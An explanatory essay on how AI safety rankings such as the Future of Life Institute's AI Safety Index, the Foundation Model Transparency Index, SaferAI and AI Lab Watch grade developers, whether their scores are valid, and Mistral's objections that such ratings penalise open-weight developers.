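# Whether AI Safety Rankings Can Fairly Compare Developers, and What to Make of Companies That Decline to Respond

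## How AI companies are graded on safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades leading AI companies on their safety practices. In the latest edition, from July 2026, the American developer Anthropic came first of nine with a C+, and the French developer Mistral came last with an F. Mistral was one of four companies that had not answered the institute's questionnaire, and it told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

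The institute is a US non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. It is one of several bodies that grade AI developers, none of which has a right to inspect the companies. They rely on what the companies publish, press reports, tests that outsiders can run on the models, and sometimes the companies' voluntary answers to questions.

A language model consists mostly of parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. An open-weight developer lets anyone download, run and change the weights of its strongest models. A closed developer keeps the weights and sells access through its own servers, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that causes problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are closed developers. Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek,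 Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai publish open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer loses most of those controls, and the work of keeping the model safe passes to whoever runs the copy. Mistral presents this as an advantage in a statement in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Much of what the raters read consists of safety frameworks. In these documents, a company says which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of capability, such as tighten security or pause development. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, where developers promised to do so. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness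 Framework. These documents began as voluntary promises but now have some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The last term, construct validity, comes from psychological testing and is the degree to which a score measures what it is named for. An arithmetic test written in difficult English has lower construct validity because some pupils will fail because of their English, not their arithmetic. A safety grade would have little construct validity if a company could raise it by writing more about safety without changing how it builds and releases models. Construct validity can be low even if the grader applies the rubric correctly, because the total may measure something else, such as willingness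 to publish.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Index first appeared in November 2024, with six companies, and the summer 2026 edition is the fourth. Competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, so the Future of Life Institute publishes the comparison partly to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

The institute first chooses its indicators, which are the items of evidence it collects on every company, such as the company's whistleblowing policy or its score on a benchmark (a standard test for models). The 37 indicators are grouped into six domains, and each company receives one letter grade per domain. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two to the Current Harms domain. The new indicators cover how a company responds to serious incidents involving its products and how it governs military use of its models.

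| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities and the methods behind them; controlled trials of how far a model helps people do harm; outside review and outside testing before release; rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on four sets of safety benchmarks; protection against further training that strips out safeguards; watermarks; user privacy; serious incidents; military use |
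| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities; control of models used inside the company; safety research; support for outside researchers |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and mandate; openness of the whistleblowing policy; its quality; the company's record with staff who raise concerns |
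| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of a model's standing instructions and intended behaviour; voluntary codes and statements; incident reporting; candour about extreme risks; stance on regulation; participation in the institute's questionnaire |

The Risk Assessment domain covers tests that a company has carried out, while Safety Frameworks covers what it has promised in writing. Information Sharing includes some matters closer to politics than to engineering, such as whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Another indicator in that domain is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire, so a failure to answer counts as evidence in itself.

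The institute chose companies by their models' rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of model performance, on 11 April 2026, and by whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top of the leaderboard on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it has kept investing in research. Mistral is new to the Index and is its only European company.

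Staff of the institute then gathered evidence on each indicator up to 3 June 2026. They read the technical documents that companies release alongside their models, research papers, company policies, blog posts, and executives' interviews and testimony. They also used benchmark results, credible news reports and assessments by other research groups. Where they could, they relied on the companies' own documents, and they used investigative journalism to learn about practices the companies had not disclosed. Specialists helped with some indicators. For example, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders who want to report risks, helped analyse whistleblowing policies.

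The questionnaire went out by e-mail on 20 April, a little over six weeks before the cutoff for evidence. Sixteen of its 35 questions concern whistleblowing. The rest cover testing by outsiders before release, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. Two questions, new in their present form, ask about each outside tester's relationship with the company, including money, governance ties and commercial dependence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not; xAI had not missed a questionnaire since the Index's first edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies answered for the previous edition.

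Questionnaire answers can give reviewers information that companies have not published. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but the reviewers also had some information on Meta and Google DeepMind, which had either described their policies in the questionnaire or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

All of this goes into evidence sheets, one set for each domain, which mark the passages that come from questionnaire answers. The sheets also give legal background. A section on China explains how binding rules, technical standards and even draft regulations shape what Chinese companies do and disclose. Without it, a reader used to American voluntary pledges might mistake a lack of pledges for a lack of safety work. Other notes match indicators to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to state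 laws in California, New York and Illinois. The institute gives reviewers these notes as context and does not use them to set grade thresholds.

Seven outside reviewers grade the companies as volunteers. Five are university researchers in machine learning or related fields: Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. They received the sheets on 3 June. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company a letter grade and, optionally, a short justification.

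The grades are based on absolute standards, which describe what earns each letter regardless of how other companies perform. All nine companies could in principle earn an A, or all nine an F. However, the institute doesn't set weights within a domain, so one reviewer grading Risk Assessment can count outside testing far more than rewards for reporting flaws, while another does the reverse.

The Safety Frameworks grades show how much discretion reviewers have. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework. Mistral and DeepSeek received an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI has a framework but received only a D, and reviewers objected that the framework gives nobody defined authority to act on its thresholds.

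An A+ is worth 4.3 points, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores. Each domain counts for one sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. If three reviewers give a company a C, a C- and a D+ in a domain, its score there is (2.0 + 1.7 + 1.3) / 3, or 1.67. The institute appears to round down when it converts scores to letters, so 1.67 would become a D+, just as Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ although a B- starts at 2.7. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far the reviewers disagreed.

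| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing | Answered questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
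| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

(One sentence in the institute's report calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, but its score tables give a C, which fits the boundary at 2.3. The AFP story on eNCA has DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of the Index's order.)

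A company can get an F for a domain in this table even if a reviewer graded it higher. Mistral has five Fs and a D-. If all five Fs were domain scores of zero, its overall score would be below 0.2. Its actual score is 0.33, so at least one reviewer must have graded Mistral above an F in at least one of those five domains.

The five companies that answered the questionnaire rank first through fifth, and the four that did not answer rank sixth through ninth. This does not establish that declining to answer lowered any company's grade, since companies with more safety work to report may be more willing to answer. The two groups are also separated by only one hundredth of a point, the gap between Z.ai, the lowest-scoring company that answered, and Alibaba Cloud, the highest-scoring company that did not.

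### Three other ratings

Other raters have made quite different choices about what to score and whom to ask. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, introduces an index that rates models rather than companies, based on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Three ratings of companies are similar enough to the Index to compare with it.

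The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that began at Stanford in 2023, scores how much developers disclose about their large general-purpose models. It does not claim to measure safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) describes 100 indicators covering a model's inputs, such as data and computing power, its properties, and its use in the world. Each indicator comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. The project asks more of companies than the Future of Life Institute does, because it asks each one to write a transparency report. The team contacted 23 companies in 2025 and scored 13. For six of them, it gathered the information itself, with help from AI agents whose findings the researchers checked by hand. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the six, as was Anthropic, although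 it did answer the Future of Life Institute. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend a good deal on the effort a company puts in. IBM scored highest, with 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14. Mistral was also in the lowest group. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the team had rewritten many of the indicators, so some of the drop may be due to those changes.

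SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only the text of safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who work there, took 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 per cent, gave each a weight in advance, and counted four areas of risk management equally. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". SaferAI sends no questionnaire. It also leaves out research papers and the documents that accompany particular models, partly because large companies publish far more of these and would gain an advantage. SaferAI claims to measure the strength of a company's written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues say that a company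 may do more or less than its framework promises. Anthropic scored highest of the twelve companies with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Mistral has no score because SaferAI rated only companies that had published a framework, and Mistral had not published the one it promised at Seoul. In the AI Safety Index, the missing framework instead contributes to an F.

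AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, who stopped maintaining it in September 2025. Stein-Perlman (2024) presented it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as a collection of what AI companies should do for safety and what they were doing, made without funding or affiliation. He used public information rather than a questionnaire. The 2025 version covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and gave each a percentage in categories such as sharing information about risks. On planning for the early arrival of dangerous capabilities, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26 per cent, Anthropic 14 and the others 0 or 1. He announced this version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better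 than nothing. A commenter asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 per cent would mean, which is in effect a question about construct validity.

These ratings are not fully independent of one another. The AI Safety Index takes its four Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied underlying evidence. For its Existential Safety domain, the Index uses AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research, with later work and missing companies added. Its reviewers still decide the grades themselves, but when two of the ratings agree about a company, it may be partly because they used the same evidence.

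Safety ratings do not always agree. SaferAI scored Meta at 21 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20, while AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20 per cent and Meta at 5. The AI Safety Index also places Google DeepMind well ahead. Because each score involves so much judgement, SaferAI's one-point gap is close to a tie, and the disagreement is over whether the two companies are level or far apart. Stelling and colleagues attribute it to differences in what each rating covers. Meta's framework is more explicit about how it models threats and monitors models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. But the broader ratings also give credit for safety research and for the documentation of individual models.

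## The case for grading companies on what they disclose

Raters cannot inspect the companies, so their evidence is always incomplete. Their defence is that people have to judge AI developers anyway. Legislators decide what to require of developers, and businesses decide whose models to build on. Without ratings, both would rely mostly on what each company chooses to say about itself. The Future of Life Institute started the Index in 2024 partly to help the public tell "genuine safety measures from empty claims".

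Companies are selective about what they disclose. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 developers they scored in 2025 had published tests of what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Good capability results help sell a model, while bad risk results might help someone sue the company. Someone reading thirteen separate launch announcements could easily miss the difference, because no company announces that it is leaving out the risk results, but a rater who asks all thirteen the same question will see it clearly.

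With a common set of questions, graders can also settle in advance what counts as an answer. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company has to state a fact explicitly to earn the point, even if it thinks the fact too obvious to mention. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that anyone could therefore rescore a company in the same way. In 2025 two researchers separately scored each of 1,300 items and agreed on 89 per cent of them. The AI Safety Index is looser because its reviewers choose their own weights, but it uses absolute standards, so a company cannot earn a good grade just by being less bad than its rivals.

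The raters also say that a company can usually improve a poor score. The Transparency Index team sends every company its draft scores, including companies that declined to write a report. In 2025 companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Most of the indicators are achievable. In 2024, 96 of the 100 were each satisfied by at least one developer, and 89 by more than one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists improvements that each company could make with "relatively modest effort", and Mistral's list begins with publishing a safety framework. Tegan Maharaj, one of the reviewers, told TIME about an earlier edition that companies with poor grades for risk assessment could start by adopting existing guidelines.

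### Disclosure as a duty

Another argument treats disclosure as part of a developer's job, rather than as evidence about something else. The developer knows more than anyone about the dangers of its model, and many of the people a failure would harm never agreed to the risk. They cannot protect themselves or press for better rules if nobody tells them about the dangers. The developer therefore owes them the information, and a company that withholds it has done something wrong even if its engineering is excellent. On this view, a low grade for secrecy records the company's failure to tell people and doesn't depend on a guess about what it is hiding.

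Several raters hold a similar view. Wan and colleagues call transparency about companies' practices "an essential public good". David Krueger, a reviewer for the Index, complained in 2026 that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is". Stuart Russell, another reviewer, puts the burden of proof on the companies. In Cumming's announcement of the winter 2025 edition, Russell asked them to prove that the yearly risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million, the standard he says nuclear reactors must meet. Instead, he said, they admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three, and can't justify those numbers. If Russell is right about the burden of proof, a rater can mark down an undisclosed practice without showing that it is bad.

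The duty applies more clearly to some of what raters ask for than to the rest. The public has an obvious interest in dangerous test results and serious incidents, but it is harder to see why a company owes everyone its organisation chart or the cost of training its model, both of which the Transparency Index scores. Companies also have reasons for keeping some things private. Google told the Transparency Index team that exact computing figures could help competitors and "bad actors" work out how it builds its models. Anthropic repeated one sentence about protecting its intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs but think companies can often say enough with little harm to themselves. Their example is protection against theft of a model's weights. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough about this to earn the point, although both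 cite security as a reason for silence elsewhere.

The Transparency Index gives credit only for public disclosures, because only these inform everyone and let the researchers check them. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they share more with their customers than with the public, and a company might also report in confidence to a government. Bommasani and colleagues concede that such limited disclosure can be valuable. A company that tells a regulator everything and the public nothing has arguably met a good part of its duty to disclose, but it would still score badly.

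Finally, the duty justifies a low mark for disclosure, such as a low grade in the Index's Information Sharing domain. Giving a company a low mark on testing because it has published nothing about its tests requires the further assumption that what companies publish is a fair guide to what they do.

### Three rounds of transparency scores

Raters also hope that grading will lead companies to disclose more. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) stated the aim of "encouraging foundation model developers to share more information". That project has published three editions, so its record is the most useful for testing whether grading has this effect.

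| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The researchers used the same 100 indicators in 2023 and 2024, so the 21-point rise in the average score did not come from new questions. But in 2024 they asked companies to report on each indicator instead of searching for the information themselves. During the grading, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise.

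Some of the new information was substantial. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card (a document describing a model's properties and limits) for Jurassic-2. Writer, an American company that sells to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its models on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting about 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate. The largest group of new facts concerned the people who write and label training data, mainly because several companies said they had not used such workers. Very little of this involved a change in what a company did. Writer, for example, was describing training it had already done.

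In 2025 the average fell by 17 points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the three averages under the statement that AI companies "grew less transparent this year". The averages alone cannot support that, because both the indicators and the companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Of the rest, 55 were new and 36 were derived from old ones, often with stricter requirements. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The highest scorer of 2024, a collaboration that included Hugging Face, was not in the 2025 edition, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were new. Six companies did not write their own reports this time, and they averaged about half the score of those that did.

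Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. Some of Mistral's fall comes from a change of product, since the 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, and the 2025 score was for Medium 3, whose weights Mistral has not released. The best evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI no longer named its supplier of computing power. The number of companies willing to write a report also fell from 14 to seven. Several companies clearly became more secretive, but the change in the average score is a poor measure of how much.

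The scores of the six companies included in all three editions rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Over the whole period, AI21 Labs gained 41 points, Amazon 27, Anthropic 10 and Google one, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Stricter indicators might lower every company's score, but they would hardly explain such different changes. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency depends mostly on how much the company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide pressures. If so, a rating may help companies that already want to be open but have little effect on those that don't.

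### What companies have changed

The most convincing precedent Bommasani and colleagues cite is from face recognition. In 2017, researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. When Raji and Buolamwini tested again a year later, all three companies had narrowed the gap considerably. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found gaps about as large as those of the original three in 2017. Amazon and Kairos serve as a rough control group, so general progress in the technology is unlikely to explain the improvement. But both studies measured the products rather than the companies' disclosures, so no company could improve its result by publishing more.

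Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own scores. The six companies they graded for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only a point below the eight that already had a grade from 2023. An earlier grade thus seems to have made little difference, while a direct request for information made a large one. (Three of the six newcomers had open-weight models, against three of the other eight, and such models tend to go with higher scores, so the comparison could hide a small effect.)

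Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half the companies now take part, up from little or no interest at first. Participation grew from three companies in the summer 2025 edition, whose answers appear in the institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), to five in the next. Five answered again in summer 2026, but the survey covered nine companies instead of eight, so the share fell. Companies can also take part without disclosing much. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, returned the 2025 questionnaire but chose "prefer not to answer" when asked whether it had a whistleblowing policy. Tegmark may know of discussions that he can't describe in public, but he gave Axios no example of a decision that resulted from them.

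Whistleblowing policies are the most likely example of documents that the Index helped to make public. In July 2025 campaigners called on AI companies to publish theirs, and both the press release from Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025) and the appeal, *Call on AI Companies*, cited the Index. Only OpenAI had published a policy by then. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire later that year, Anthropic said it had a policy that was not public but expected "to share more publicly in the near future" (Future of Life Institute, *Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). By June 2026 it had published one. The timing suggests that the Index and the campaign may have helped, but Anthropic may have intended to publish anyway, and nobody can separate the effect of the grade from that of the campaign.

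OpenAI, by contrast, first published its policy after revelations about its agreements restricting criticism of the company, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk. The published copy is dated October 2024, a month before the first Index came out. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a revised version, explaining that it regards rigorous debate as essential to safety. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found that the revision partly met its earlier criticisms. Concerns about AI safety now have their own category, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing a case. This is closer to a change in practice than a newly published document is, because staff can hold the company to specific promises. But it is still a change to a written procedure, and OpenAI would also have to keep those promises.

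Wan and colleagues credit the Transparency Index with prompting new disclosures about security. An earlier study looked at 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models' weights. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not show how many companies began disclosing their measures. A company that describes its security measures has also not necessarily strengthened them.

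Companies have also published fuller safety frameworks, but legal requirements are an obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did so as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, a risk also named in the European Union's code of practice. Companies can also promise less in a longer framework. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

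The Index's grades show little general improvement. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta's grade rose, while three stayed the same and four fell. The Index may still have had an effect, since the companies might have done worse without it.

### Writing for the grader

If ratings mostly change what companies publish, companies may simply learn to write for the grader. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people make it their target. Their 2024 rules left some room for such gaming, because each company chose which of its models to submit as its flagship and could in principle have picked the one it had documented best.

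There is good evidence that companies adapt their writing to the way they are graded. In 2025 the Transparency Index team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator. Answers became longer and more alike, and addressed the scoring criteria more directly. IBM, the top scorer, copied the format of the examples in almost every answer. G42 received more direct help with its safety framework from SaferAI, which then rated it.

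IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' examples, but they include real information, such as numerical results from its risk tests and an estimate that its model cost $10 million. The researchers gave out the examples to get answers like these, so copying the format is not the same as gaming the score. Companies' tendency to answer the easy questions is more worrying. In 2024, 12 of 14 developers described the risks of their models, but only five had evaluated them for unintentional harm and four for intentional harm. A company could raise its score considerably by writing descriptions, without running any new tests. This doesn't establish that any company has done so to improve its grade, and it would be difficult to tell from a company's published documents.

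How much a company can raise its score by writing documents depends on what the rater asks for. Mistral could follow the Future of Life Institute's advice to publish a safety framework by writing one, but it would have to change its models to follow the advice to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Raters can also make their questions harder to satisfy with words, as the Transparency Index team did in 2025. After that change, the index's scores were no longer cleanly comparable with those from earlier years, which made it harder to tell whether three years of grading had changed anything.

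## The objections of the graded companies

Four companies did not answer the questionnaire for the Summer 2026 Index, and AFP and Axios reported a reaction to the results from only one of them, Mistral. Asked by AFP to comment on its last place, Mistral said the framework isn't suited to its approach to developing AI models. AFP's story on eNCA only paraphrases this reply and gives no reasons for it.

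Mistral told Axios that the Index's approach penalizes open-source efforts. Because its models are open-weight, Mistral said, businesses decide how to deploy and fine-tune them (train them further for their own purposes), and can build in the safety controls their situation requires. Mistral also warned of the risk of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", and called open models that outsiders can scrutinize "the check on that concentration of power".

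Neither outlet reports why Mistral did not answer the questionnaire. Max Tegmark told AFP that the institute had "reached out many, many times". Mistral's remark about the framework was a comment on its rank, though it could easily be mistaken for an explanation of why it didn't respond. Neither report mentions a particular grade or piece of evidence that Mistral thinks is wrong.

Mistral's statement to Axios makes three claims: that the Index grades the wrong party, because customers make many of the safety decisions; that openness itself makes models safer; and that the Index leaves out the danger of a few companies controlling AI. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two. The statement is only a few sentences long, but much of the reasoning behind it appears in Mistral's other publications and in interviews with its chief executive, Arthur Mensch.

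### Safety decisions that customers make

A month after the Index came out, Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) presented a small open-weight model that checks whether text or images break a rule. Most such filters learn a fixed list of harms in training, so a customer who wants a different list has to retrain the filter. With Shieldstral, the customer writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence, and gets a score for how likely the answer is yes. Mistral chose this design because the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform, and it concludes that there is no single "correct" set of categories.

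A common set of safety benchmarks may be a poor way to compare developers. A model that refuses to write attack code will score well on a refusal test, but it will be of little use to a security team that needs to attack its own systems to find weaknesses. An open-weight developer can let customers decide which requests to refuse, since they know who is asking and why. The benchmark result would then show a missing safeguard even if every customer had installed a better one.

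Much the same applies to monitoring. Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA, donnant aux sociétés plus de contrôle* (2026) reports that organisations can run Mistral's latest model, Large 4, on their own servers. Mistral can't watch for misuse there, but it can supply customers with monitoring tools. Constantin's *'A cover for the negligence'* (2026) describes an interview in which Mensch said that companies need systems to contain AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), because agents with many tools can "do things that you do not expect". He added that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor their agents. None of the Index's 37 indicators specifically covers safety tools for customers.

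Mistral and the Future of Life Institute disagree more directly about fine-tuning. One of the institute's indicators is whether a developer prevents fine-tuning from disabling a model's safeguards, while Mistral presents fine-tuning as a way for customers to add safeguards. For example, a hospital might train a model to stop answering questions about drug doses. If the developer kept the weights to itself, it would decide whether the hospital could do this.

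The underlying principle is that whoever can control a risk should be graded on it. A customer that runs its own copy of a model has most of that control and knows far more about the model's users than the developer does. Grading the developer on the customer's controls would be like grading a chemical supplier on fire safety in its customers' laboratories. Under this principle, the developer is still answerable for work that only it can do, such as testing a model before anyone else has it.

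### Openness as a safety measure

Mistral did not explain to Axios how outside scrutiny makes a model safer, but the usual argument starts with how hard it is to test a closed model. Outsiders have to send their requests through the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse them an account, restrict what they ask, or replace the model halfway through their study. Outsiders also see the model's answers but not the internal calculations that produced them.

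Anyone with enough computing power can test a downloaded model without asking permission. Researchers can trace its internal calculations and retrain it to see how easily they can remove its safeguards. They can also keep an unchanged copy so that anyone who doubts their results can repeat the work. A closed developer might invite a few groups to test a model before launch, whereas an open model is available to everyone, including critics who would like to embarrass the company. Defenders of open-source software have long argued that more people looking at a program will find more of its flaws, and the same argument applies to models.

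How much outsiders can examine depends on what the company releases. According to the European Open Source AI Index (2026), Mistral published the weights of both the finished Large 3 model and its base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Researchers can compare the two to study what the later training changed. The index found no training code and no datasheet, a document that describes the training data, so outsiders can learn much less about how Mistral built the model than about the model itself. Mistral also does not release the weights of some models, such as Medium 3.

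The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, which strengthens the argument for defenders of open models. If a closed developer reports that its model, with the safeguards removed, could not help someone make a weapon, outsiders mostly have to trust the report. With an open-weight model, they can remove the safeguards and test it themselves. On this view, releasing the weights is better evidence than a developer's report about itself, and a fair rating would give credit for it. The Index has an indicator for letting unaffiliated experts test a model before release, and another, on support for outside research, that takes account of access to models, but it has none for giving everyone that access.

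Openness may also help people defend themselves. Mistral says that Large 4 has advanced programming and cybersecurity abilities, and an organisation that runs the model on its own machines can search its software for flaws without sending the code to a supplier. Mensch has argued that the French army should not let Anthropic's Mythos, a closed model with exceptional hacking ability, scan its code. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* says his reason is that this would create a dependency that would be nearly impossible to reverse. An open model could scan the code without creating that dependency. But attackers can download the same model, so this part of the argument holds only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

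### Control by a few companies

The Future of Life Institute partly concedes Mistral's point about concentrated power. It includes "concentration of power" in a list of harms that standard benchmarks don't capture, and plans to cover more such harms in later editions. The Index's governance indicators don't cover how many people depend on a company or whether they have alternatives.

In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and users abroad lost access without warning. The administration lifted the ban on 30 June, a couple of weeks later, according to eNCA. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of a deeper problem and urges European states to make their technological dependence a priority. A government can order a developer to shut off models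 running on the developer's own servers, but neither can so easily shut off copies that customers have already downloaded.

Mensch has made a commercial version of this argument on LinkedIn, warning businesses that the providers of closed models gain "immense leverage" over them. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* quotes the further charge that some AI labs use what they learn from customers' data to go after the most successful of those customers. Mensch advises businesses to keep their data in open systems and set their own access rules for AI. As The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* points out, the argument also promotes Mistral's products. Mensch makes a political version in a foreword on Mistral's website about Europe, where he says that relying on foreign technology means less control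 over Europe's future and possibly "the erosion of our democratic freedoms".

This is an objection to a safety rating only if concentration is a safety problem and not just a matter of business or sovereignty. The argument would roughly be that when a few closed developers decide what models may do, each mistake affects everyone who relies on them. A rule that is too lax exposes all of their users at once, and one that is too strict takes a legitimate tool away from people who had no say in it. A company or government that controls the strongest models could also abuse them, and nobody else would have a comparable model with which to resist. On this view, people who fear that humanity will lose control of AI should also fear most of humanity losing it to a few companies.

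Releasing a model's weights worsens some dangers, such as misuse by someone who has removed the safeguards. If release also makes concentration less likely, a rating that counts only the dangers release worsens will be biased against open-weight developers, even if every individual grade is accurate.

In Franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), an interview headlined with the quotation "solidify monopolies", Mensch also questions the motives of closed developers. He regards OpenAI and Anthropic's calls for regulation as a way to keep competitors from catching up. Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, made a similar charge in a speech at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026. According to Belshaw's summary in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), LeCun thinks fears about AI are being exaggerated, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source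 alternatives.

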